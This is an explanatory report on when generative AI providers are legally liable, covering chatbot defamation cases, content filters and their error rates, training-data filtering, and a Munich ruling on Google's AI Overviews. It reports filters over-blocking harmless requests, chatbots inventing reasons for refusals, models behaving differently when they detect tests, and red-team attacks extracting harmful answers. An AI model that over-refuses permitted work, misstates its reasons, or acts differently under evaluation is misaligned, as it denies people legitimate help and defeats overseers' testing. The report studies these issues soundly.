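# Holding generative AI providers accountable for outputs or for development practices

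## Two ways to hold an AI provider responsible

Generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, produce text, images or other material at a user's request. Some of this material is false, illegal or harmful, and courts and governments in several countries are deciding when the provider, the company behind the service, is responsible for it. Output-level accountability bases responsibility on the text, image or action the system produced. Process-level accountability bases it on how the provider designed, trained, tested, released and supervised the system. Most laws combine the two, and how they do so determines whether a careful company can still lose a case.

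In a hypothetical case, a man looking for a dentist types a dentist's name into a chatbot, which falsely replies that she has a conviction for insurance fraud. The man books elsewhere and forwards the reply to two friends. Engineers call this kind of error, in which a model presents false information as fact, a hallucination. Before release, the provider had carefully tested the model on questions about private people and had made invented crimes rare without eliminating them.

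### From training data to the user's screen

That reply was the result of a long process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns from those examples. In post-training, or fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. They alternate this with tests until the results meet their specification. To turn the model into a service, developers combine it with a chat window, web access and often a filter, which is software that detects and blocks harmful requests or replies. After release, they monitor the system's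 performance and update it.

The law can attach a duty at any of these points.

| Stage | Who usually acts | A duty the law could impose | In the dentist's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developer | Record sources, remove unlawful material | An article names her as a witness in a fraud trial |
| Pre-training | Developer | Document the training | The model associates her name with fraud |
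| Fine-tuning | Developer, sometimes a deployer | Train the model to decline when it lacks information | The model answers anyway |
| Testing | Developer | Test for known errors and keep the results | Tests show a low rate of invented crimes |
| Integration | Provider or deployer | Add filters or source checks | The filter misses the accusation |
| Release | Provider or deployer | Warn users, or hold the system back | A notice says that answers may be wrong |
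| The reply | The system, at a user's request | Answer for a false statement | The man reads the accusation |
| Monitoring | Provider or deployer | Handle complaints, report serious incidents | She writes to complain |

Regulators have not settled on the same points. *Navigating Governance Paradigms* (Luna, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compares official documents from the EU, the United States, China, Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It sorts their contents under data, model, generated content and ethics, and counts fifteen kinds of governance activity, only one of which was consistent across all six jurisdictions.

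Several companies may be involved between the training data and the dentist. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish the developer, who creates and trains the model; the deployer, who adapts it for a particular use; the user, who gets output from it; and the recipient, who is affected by the output but had no part in producing it. (In the EU's AI Act, "provider" means the developer and "deployer" means roughly the user.) This report uses "provider" more broadly, for any company that develops a system or offers it to the public under its own name. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while the user knows how it will be used but may not know its weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that holding any one party solely responsible makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

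Providers' terms of service make users responsible for the output. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes this and argues that some of the legal responsibility has to stay with the provider. The dentist's case shows why, since she never accepted any terms. If the chatbot ran on a clinic-review website that had licensed the model from a larger company, she might not know whom to sue. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, proposes joint and several liability when two or more careless deployers or users together cause a single harm, so that the victim can collect the full sum from any of them. It concedes that the cost could fall hard on small firms.

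### Strict liability for the output

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm without proof that it was careless. If this rule applied to outputs, the dentist would have to show that the provider's service produced the accusation, that the accusation was false and about her, that somebody else read it, and that it harmed her. A screenshot and the man's testimony would prove most of this. She would win even though the provider had tested its service carefully.

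The dentist could still fail to prove harm. Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that in England the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when only one person saw the statement and did not believe it. Chatbot replies also vary from user to user, so it is hard to tell how many people saw a statement. In the dentist's case, one reader believed it and two more may have. That might not be enough, however strict the rule on fault is.

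Product liability is the best-known strict regime, but it is only partly strict. American courts adopted it in the middle of the twentieth century because injured people could rarely prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it has since drifted back towards negligence for complaints about a product's design or warnings. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate, so the court has to examine the maker's process. Makers are still liable regardless of their choices only for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its own design. A hallucination resembles a design problem more than a manufacturing defect, since every copy of the model is the same.

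Jurisdictions also differ on whether product liability covers software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. English law probably does not yet cover pure software, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. Whittaker summarises its July 2026 legal statement on AI harms in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The dentist would gain little from either regime, because the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, and her loss is to her reputation.

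Regulators' outcome rules become less strict in a similar way. EU data protection law makes the organisation in charge of personal data responsible for results, and authorities have refused to accept "the algorithm did it" as an excuse. In March 2023 Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, partly because the service was putting personal data in its replies without a legal ground. But regulators also publish guidance, and they tend to treat firms that followed it more leniently. Reed and colleagues think this adds up to a standard of "due diligence", which is higher than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. The provider's conduct can therefore affect the penalty even when a rule appears to concern only the output.

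### Shields, notices and takedown

Other rules, known as intermediary shields, protect a company from liability for carrying content supplied by others. The reasoning is that a website with millions of contributors cannot check every post in advance. Some shields hold even after a complaint, as Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally does. Under notice and takedown, a service that has been told about a particular unlawful item keeps its protection only if it acts promptly.

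If notice and takedown applied to the chatbot, the dentist would recover nothing for the first reply, however carelessly the provider had tested the chatbot, because nobody had notified the provider. To win later, she would have to prove that she sent a notice, that it identified the accusation clearly enough to act on, and that the provider failed to stop the accusation within the time the law allows. Careful testing would not protect a provider that ignored her notice. Notice and takedown would also be hard to apply in practice, because a chatbot has no stored post to delete and can generate the same accusation again for the next user.

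It is also doubtful that the shield applies here, because the provider's own system generated the sentence about fraud. In its draft statement, the UK Taskforce asked whether the creator of an autonomous AI might count as a "secondary" publisher, the kind that statute protects. The Taskforce dropped that framing in the final version, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, and asks instead whether a party "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A party that deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business is more likely to meet that test. Peter Henderson worried in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that the more a developer shapes what a model says, the weaker its claim to be passing on other people's words. A shield of that kind could reward companies for doing less safety work.

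### A duty of care

The duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, lies between strict liability and pure process rules. A bad output gives rise to the claim, but liability is based on fault, so the provider pays damages only if it took less care than the law required. On the facts supposed, the dentist loses under this rule. She must prove everything she had to prove under strict liability, and also show what a reasonable provider would have done, that this provider did not do it, and that the failure led to the false reply.

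The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit and it falsely said that Walters was accused of embezzlement. This was apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons: the journalist had seen the warnings and could not reasonably have taken the reply as fact, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damage, and he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

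The ruling on fault matters most for the dentist. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took". Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert. The court found from the expert's testimony that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman thought the suit hopeless, but in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) he raised the difficulty that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller firms may not.

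Notice can matter under this rule too, as evidence of what the provider knew. The activist Robert Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements from its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault, which he says appeared after he had complained publicly and sent two letters to Google's legal department. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Adams, refused to dismiss the claim (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams held that ignored letters could help prove this, and distinguished *Walters* because that case was decided after the parties had gathered evidence. The ruling establishes only that Starbuck's account is possible, but it suggests that the dentist should write to the provider early and keep a copy.

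Under English negligence law, a provider's liability would depend in part on what it could foresee. According to Whittaker's summary, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for unforeseeable uses, but the maker of a narrowly targeted application probably will be liable for harm. Asking a chatbot about a named person is a highly foreseeable use. Proving that a particular omission in training produced a particular sentence is much harder than showing foreseeability. Where several parties have each broken a duty and contributed to the same harm, the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court could not accept proof that each "materially contributed", according to Mishcon de Reya.

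### A rule that requires documented testing

A provider can break a process rule even if its chatbot never defames anyone, so a regulator need not show that someone like the dentist was harmed. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document training and testing and to pass information to those who adapt the model. If a model poses systemic risks, which the Act uses to mean risks of large-scale harm, the developer must also evaluate and reduce them and report serious incidents. In an investigation, the regulator would have to show that a required test never took place, that the records are missing or false, or that the developer skipped a step the law required after a bad result. A careful provider would again win the case, and the dentist, who is not a party, would receive nothing.

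Checking compliance takes a different kind of examination. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes a narrow audit, which feeds a system inputs and assesses the outputs, from a broad one, which examines how the organisation governs its development work. It places the AI Act in the broad category. An auditor can combine the two, for example by putting ten thousand questions about private people to the chatbot and then asking to see what the provider did when its own staff ran the same test.

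The file can also be used in court. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* predicts that providers who commit to the code of practice under the AI Act will expect lower liability if they follow it diligently. If judges agree, a process rule written for regulators would help define reasonable care in the dentist's lawsuit.

### The argument for each approach

The first argument for output rules is that they don't require victims to have evidence of how a model was developed. The dentist has the reply but not the training data, test results or internal emails, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models. Under a fault-based rule, she can lose simply because she cannot get the facts. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally prefers to examine how a person and an AI system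 interacted, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where evidence of the interaction is unavailable. An output rule also lets engineers choose the remedy, and they may find a cheaper one than any regulator would have prescribed.

The Georgia court objected that a developer could not then operate a chatbot at all without facing liability. That is true, but a developer can face liability without having to close. If claimants must still prove real harm, the provider will owe nothing for most hallucinations, and it can insure against the rest or raise its price. The more serious problem is that a provider might block every question about a named person's record, including questions about dentists who really did commit fraud.

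Process rules can apply before anyone is harmed, and they can address problems that no single reply reveals. Suppose that one in 10,000 answers about private people invents a crime, and that users ask 500,000 such questions a day. That would produce 50 false accusations a day. Anyone accused who found out would see only one mistake, and only someone with the test results would see the rate. Some dangers are also too serious to leave to lawsuits after an attack. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

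The weakness of process rules is that a provider can document its process well and still release an unsafe system. Reed and colleagues warn that governance can become a performance, and that thorough monitoring may hurt a firm by creating evidence of what it knew. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues against leaving risk management so largely to developers and deployers, whose routines can screen out information regulators need. It adds that harm often comes from how people use a system over time, for instance in long conversations that weaken the effect of a model's safety training, which tests of single replies will miss. Tests before release also do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a clean result may partly reflect how a model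 behaves when it detects a test.

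## Filtering and monitoring what a model produces

Tests before release miss some failures, so providers also check what their systems produce while people are using them. This is a form of content moderation, which means finding material that breaks the law or a service's rules and blocking, removing or labelling it. Social media companies developed most of these methods for users' posts. AI providers have adapted them to text and images that their own systems generate, although some of the assumptions behind these methods no longer hold.

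### From the usage policy to the suspended account

A provider publishes a usage policy, which tells people what they may not do with the service. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter threatening a neighbour. Software may check the prompt before the model receives it, by looking for banned words or by using a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category such as threats. If the prompt gets through, the model may refuse, because its developers rewarded refusals of such requests during fine-tuning. If the model writes the letter anyway, an output filter can block it before the user sees it. The provider may also warn the user or, after repeated attempts, suspend the account. Some services have a button or form for reporting bad replies that get past these checks.

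Unlike a trained refusal, which is part of the model, a filter is separate software that the provider can adjust or remove. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can therefore offer one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. A filter also need not end the conversation. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it sent queries on some risky topics to a less capable model to answer.

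Other companies can add checks too. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, gives the example of Snapchat, which added precautions to the chatbot in its app. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, went further in 2022 by moderating a model itself rather than its outputs. It blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which was based on posts from a far-right message board.

### What social media's methods take for granted

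*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the moderation policies of 14 online tools from American companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Most of the policies were collected in September 2024. Like social media policies, they listed forbidden content, combined automated detection with human review, and set penalties for users. One difference was that the rules covered both what users type (for ten of the tools) and what the system generates (for thirteen). For twelve tools, the policies made users ultimately liable for both, as social networks do with their members' posts.

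Suspending users makes more sense on a social network, where users write the posts and a suspended user can no longer post. A chatbot user writes only the prompt, and the provider's system composes the reply, partly at random, so an innocent prompt can lead to a harmful output. The man who asked about a dentist broke no rule, and suspending his account would not correct the chatbot.

Takedown also works poorly when nothing was posted publicly. Deleting the reply from the man's private conversation would not retrieve the copies he forwarded to his friends. Providers therefore focus on stopping a reply before anyone sees it. For example, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the campaigns before the 2024 US election, according to Gao and colleagues.

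A law that requires action only after a notice will miss many harmful chatbot replies, because someone must first see the reply and object to it. On a social network, thousands of strangers may see a threatening post, and any of them can report it. A chatbot's reply is often seen only by the person who asked for it. The user who wanted the threatening letter will not complain, and the neighbour does not know about it until it arrives. Reporting channels were also scarce. Six of the 14 tools explained how to report copyright infringement, and only five explained how to report other problematic output.

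### What users complain about

Gao and colleagues also studied how moderation works in practice, using discussions in seven Reddit forums about six of the tools. They searched for words such as "censor" and "ban" and kept 1,123 posts that concerned moderation in general or creative work such as stories and pictures. They analysed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments, and at least two researchers coded each item.

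Users of all six tools described cases in which moderation had stopped pornography, scams, hate speech or similar material, and some were glad of it. But users of five tools complained that filters blocked harmless requests. One user could not ask for a "headshot", meaning a portrait, and assumed that the filter had blocked the word for its violent sense. Users of five tools also found the filters inconsistent. For example, a request for Batman and Catwoman getting married failed, while one for Nightwing and Starfire getting married worked. Users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored context. Fiction writers, for instance, could not get violent scenes that would be ordinary in a novel. Gahntz recounts an early problem of this kind at Midjourney, which tried to prevent sexualised images by banning a list of anatomical words, including "cervix".

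Users often could not find out what they had done wrong. Many received only a general notice, and when they asked the chatbot for the reason, it sometimes invented one. If a separate filter made the decision, the chatbot may have had no information about it. Only five of the 14 policies clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals concerned suspended accounts rather than blocked replies. One user waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account.

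The sample cannot show how often filters go wrong. People are more likely to post about a refusal that annoyed them than about an ordinary reply, and someone who obtained harmful material has little reason to report the failure. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, and providers have changed their filters since. The study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes filters make and of how little users could do about them.

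### Rare harms and false alarms

When harmful replies are rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless replies than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 1 billion replies a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 in total, are seriously harmful. The filter catches 95% of these, so it stops 9,500 and misses 500. It also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless replies, or about 5 million. The second column shows the results if the provider reduces this false-block rate to 0.01%.

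| Illustration: one day's replies | False-block rate 0.5% | False-block rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies stopped | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Harmful replies missed | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless replies blocked | About 5 million | About 100,000 |
| Share of blocked replies that were harmful | 0.2% | 9% |
| Staff needed to review every block, at one minute each and eight hours a day | About 10,400 | About 230 |

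An overall accuracy figure would hide all of this, because software that never blocked anything would classify 99.999% of the replies correctly. A court or regulator that wants to know whether a filter is reasonable needs at least the share of harmful replies it misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks. The same caution applies to numerical tests of outputs, such as those China uses.

Providers publish error rates, but these cover different parts of the system and different sets of requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a test with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the test without the extra filters it uses in the finished service. With no added instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the requests. On claude.ai, the consumer service, where the model also receives standing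 safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%, so harmful responses fell from about 53 per 1,000 requests to about 5. The model also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

The separate filters for cybersecurity were less precise. Anthropic expected them to keep blocking some harmless work because it had chosen a wider safety margin for a more capable model. They caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters had at its launch in June, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

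Error rates also vary with the task. Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. When it worked as a coding agent, writing and running programs, it refused only 84.3% of prohibited requests related to hacking and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted ones. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful requests than these tests do, and most of its harmless requests are easier to recognise, so multiplying a test's error rate by a day's traffic would give a poor estimate of that day's errors.

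The coding results show that a developer can reduce both kinds of error at once. The previous version, Haiku 4.5, refused 66.6% of the prohibited requests and helped with 88.7% of the permitted ones. But a new model does not always reduce both. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

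Filters can also make a service worse at tasks unrelated to the danger. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line. According to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks that didn't involve hacking.

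Determined attackers are a harder test than ordinary users. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to get answers to 200 harmful or potentially harmful queries from Fable 5.1 and obtained useful information for two. That is a good result, but two successful attacks can matter more than thousands of blocked trivial outputs if the information is dangerous enough.

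A provider can decide not to release a model because its filters are not good enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. His company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That standard was Anthropic's own. An output-level rule could not have required the pause, because a model that the public cannot use has not yet produced anything harmful for the public to complain about.

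### What the text of a reply does not reveal

A filter that checks only the text of a reply cannot determine whether a factual claim is true. For example, a false statement that a dentist was convicted of fraud would look the same as a true one. To stop the false statement, the provider would have to check it against a reliable source or block every statement about a named person's crimes.

Other replies become harmful only through later use. A shop might routinely email customers to ask them to update their bank details, but an impostor could use the same email for fraud. A realistic picture of a politician may be satire until somebody posts it as news. Twelve of the 14 tools that Gao and colleagues studied had rules about what users do with outputs, and eight prohibited passing them off as human work. But a provider has little power to enforce such rules once the user has copied the text.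 Anthropic found a few test sessions in which replies permitted by its policy later contributed to a working attack.

Providers decide what to block partly by guessing who is likely to be asking. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, the readable text of a program, because the people defending the program usually have it. Filters block the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers more often work from those. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, but the filters block them too.

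A provider could make better guesses by monitoring whole conversations or an account's history, but users would lose privacy. People may tell a chatbot about an illness or a divorce that they would never mention in a public post. Seven of the 14 tools disclosed automated detection in their policies, and five disclosed human review. In the illustration with a 0.5% false-block rate, staff who reviewed every block would read more than 500 harmless conversations for each harmful one. With automated review, fewer people see the conversations. Anthropic, for instance, had a language model grade samples of real traffic and combined the results with a method meant to protect users' privacy. But the provider still has to process the conversations. If it keeps logs so that someone like the dentist can later prove what the chatbot said, those logs will also contain whatever else the user told the chatbot.

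The law can add to the pressure to block too much. A provider that misses a threat may face a lawsuit or a fine, while one that wrongly blocks a short story usually faces only an annoyed user with no appeal. Suppose a stricter setting of the filter in the illustration would catch 99% of harmful replies instead of 95%, but raise the false-block rate from 0.01% to 0.5%. Each day it would stop 400 more harmful replies and block about 4.9 million more harmless ones, or roughly 12,000 for each additional harmful reply stopped. A provider penalized only for misses has a reason to choose this setting. That many false blocks may be justified to stop instructions for a biological weapon, but hardly to stop crude jokes, so a sensible provider would set different thresholds for different harms.

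*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) concludes that governments should regulate chatbot output lightly because of the drawbacks of overregulation. Chatbots compete with one another and with other sources of information, and Zhang argues that enough competition can reduce the risks from hateful content, bias and misinformation. Mandatory content bans, licences, rules on training data and notice procedures would then be unnecessary. Privacy and copyright are exceptions, because markets protect them less well. Zhang prefers transparency, audits and ways of tracing where content came from. In lawsuits, Zhang would have courts first confirm that real harm occurred and then apply a version of the Hand formula, a test from American negligence law that compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent.

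Competition would do little for the dentist. The man never compared the chatbot's answer with another source, and there may be no other source about a private person's record. The dentist is not the provider's customer, so she cannot punish it by switching to a rival. Competition may even reward carelessness about dangerous instructions, since people who want them will look for the least careful service. Zhang's test for precautions is more persuasive than the claim about markets. For the stricter setting above, a court applying the test would have to weigh the benefit of the 400 extra successes against the 4.9 million extra blocks.

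### Updating a filter or retraining the model

The best argument for filters is that providers can update them quickly. Within hours of receiving the dentist's letter, the provider could add a rule that blocks replies linking her name to fraud. Retraining the model takes far longer and may introduce new errors. With the rule in place, the model would still associate her with the crime, and it might block true information about a convicted dentist with the same name. But the rule would protect her while engineers worked on a better fix.

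The same flexibility makes it harder to establish later what system a user was dealing with. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, many users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, outside testers found that its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker model. Someone who sues over a reply may therefore need to know which filters were running that day as well as which model produced it. A rule requiring providers to keep dated records of filter changes would help.

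Filters protect people only while the provider controls the service. Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters, so what the model learned in training matters much more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could prevent a model from learning dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model learned from the full collection of documents, while the others learned from versions without the biology documents that might help someone develop a weapon.

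To do this with little computing power, the researchers searched every document for terms from a list. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further attention. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest. In another version, they used a classifier during the last phase of training to pick out flagged documents that were safe to keep. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. To avoid testing for actual weapons knowledge, the researchers then gave each model multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

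The filtered models did poorly on these questions, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 more training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safety treatment only after their main training. Filtering the data before training therefore changed what the models could later produce, even when someone tried to reverse its effects.

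Data filtering also has limits. The models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it with the question, as a search tool might, and none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also works best when the harm depends on specialised knowledge, which a model doesn't need to write an insult or invent a criminal conviction. Removing the article about the fraud trial might have prevented the false association with the dentist, or it might have left the model to guess from even less information.

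When asked for dangerous knowledge, however, two chatbots could give the same refusal for different reasons, one because it never learned the material and the other because a filter blocked its answer. Only the second becomes dangerous if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. A regulator would need training records or tests with the filter switched off to tell them apart.

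## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A court can hold a provider responsible for a false statement without training records or filter tests. In May 2026 a court in Munich ordered Google to stop claiming in its AI Overviews that two publishers run scams. AI Overviews are summaries that Google's search engine generates and places above the ordinary results. The publishers' main evidence was saved copies of two overviews, the article that both cited, and a sworn statement.

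### From the first search to the injunction

The claimants are a Munich publishing house, which has twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), a search for the two terms on 20 January 2026 produced an overview that began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The overview linked the shop to two other companies and to "subscription traps", in which customers sign up for paid subscriptions without realising it. It also said that the business changed its name to avoid being identified, ignored letters and failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, and it advised readers not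 to pay unjustified demands. A second overview, on 26 January, contained similar accusations and a new one about unexpected bills after telephone calls.

Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business. That article did not mention the publishers at all.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email, demanding that it remove the text and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the text reappeared. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and referred the lawyers to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February the search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

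In court, Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. It said the publishers' complaints did not meet that standard because nobody could see at a glance that the publishers had no ties to the two companies. Google also produced negative customer reviews and forum posts about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders.

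On 28 May the court granted most of what the publishers requested. If Google repeats the prohibited statements, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of its managers.

### Three reasons for treating the overview as Google's own

German law distinguishes two kinds of "interferer", meaning someone who can be ordered to stop infringing another's rights. A direct interferer causes the infringement by its own conduct, while an indirect one contributes to what somebody else does. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that courts have long treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, which are liable only after notice of an obvious infringement. The Munich court classified Google as a direct interferer. Fault is irrelevant to this kind of claim, so the publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless.

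The first reason was that the overview used its own words and structure. It began with "Yes", which confirmed the suspicion in the search, then described the supposed scam and recommended what to do about it. No source had arranged the material that way. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court held Google responsible for the results. Taken alone, this reason would make almost every chatbot reply the provider's statement, even a faithful summary, because almost every reply is in the system's own words.

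The court's second reason, introduced with "above all", was that the overview contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the two companies or reported name changes among them. This reason is narrower and covers only what engineers would call hallucinations.

The third reason was that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, a victim whose case required investigation would have no adequate remedy against anyone. The publishers could not sue the websites, because the websites had never made the accusations. This is a good argument against limiting Google's duty to obvious violations, but a weaker one for holding Google liable before anyone complains, since requiring it to investigate every properly explained complaint would mostly solve the same problem.

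The court also considered the EU's Digital Services Act, which shields companies that merely host other people's content. It held that the shield did not protect Google, because Google had done more than host. The Act also allows national courts to order a service to end an infringement, so even a company that qualifies for the shield may have to obey an injunction.

### The earlier rulings on search and autocomplete

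Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 the court held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them. It reasoned that the internet would be practically unusable without search engines, and that a general duty to check could threaten their existence. A search engine also has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it usually cannot investigate their claims. It therefore has to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is clear at first sight.

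Munich Regional Court I found that neither argument applied to AI Overviews. Links already make the mass of online information usable, so people can do without overviews. Google can also check an overview against the pages it draws on, without contacting their authors. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered nothing to support this.

The 2013 ruling on autocomplete was harder to distinguish. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that search suggestions were the provider's own content because its software combined the terms, but required the provider to act only once it knew of a possible violation. Content can therefore be a provider's own without making the provider liable from the moment it appears. The Munich court replied that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview gives an answer based on its own weighing of the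 results. An answer can do more damage than a suggested question, but that does not explain why Google should be expected to discover a false answer before anyone complains. A better explanation is that Google can compare an overview with its sources.

The court said one might consider requiring Google to check a particular statement only after somebody had reported it as possibly unlawful. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is, since other courts could use it to demand better handling of complaints.

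### Why links to the sources did not help Google

Google also argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check an overview. The court answered with a rule from German press law about people who read only the front page. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside would correct the reader's impression. The court applied the same rule to the overview, which made sense on its own and gave no indication that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. The court added that if users had to open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

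Part of this reasoning depends on how the overview looked. A prominent warning beside the accusation would have given users a reason to doubt it. But under the court's broader principle, a speaker usually remains liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it, so a warning alone would probably not have protected Google from liability.

### Which accusations the court prohibited

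The court examined each accusation separately. German law treats a claim as a statement of fact if it can be proved true or false. It protects opinions more strongly and does not require them to be well founded. The rest of the court's reasoning led to these results, according to LG München I (2026), the official German text of the judgment.

| Accusation | Classification | What decided it | Prohibited? |
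|---|---|---|---|
| Known for dubious practices or scams | Opinion | It rested on the false link to two other companies | Yes |
| Connected with those companies | Fact | A sworn statement denied it, and Google had no substantial reply | Yes |
| Lures customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Reviews described poor service, not unwitting subscriptions | Yes |
| Bills customers after calls that never happened | Fact | The cited article concerned another business | Yes, for the parent company |
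| Demands money already paid, changes names, withholds content, cannot be reached | Fact | Google had to support these claims, and reviews were not enough | Yes |
| Works with a debt collector | Fact | The publishers had to disprove it and did not | No |
| Sells subscriptions and collects debts in a dubious way | Readers' possible inference | The court found it in neither overview | No |

The court treated the first accusation as an opinion. Google can rely on freedom of expression in principle, but the court gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm generated the opinion and it expressed nobody's conviction. The court regarded AI search mainly as a business activity. The opinion also rested on a false factual claim, and the publishers' interest in their reputation prevailed.

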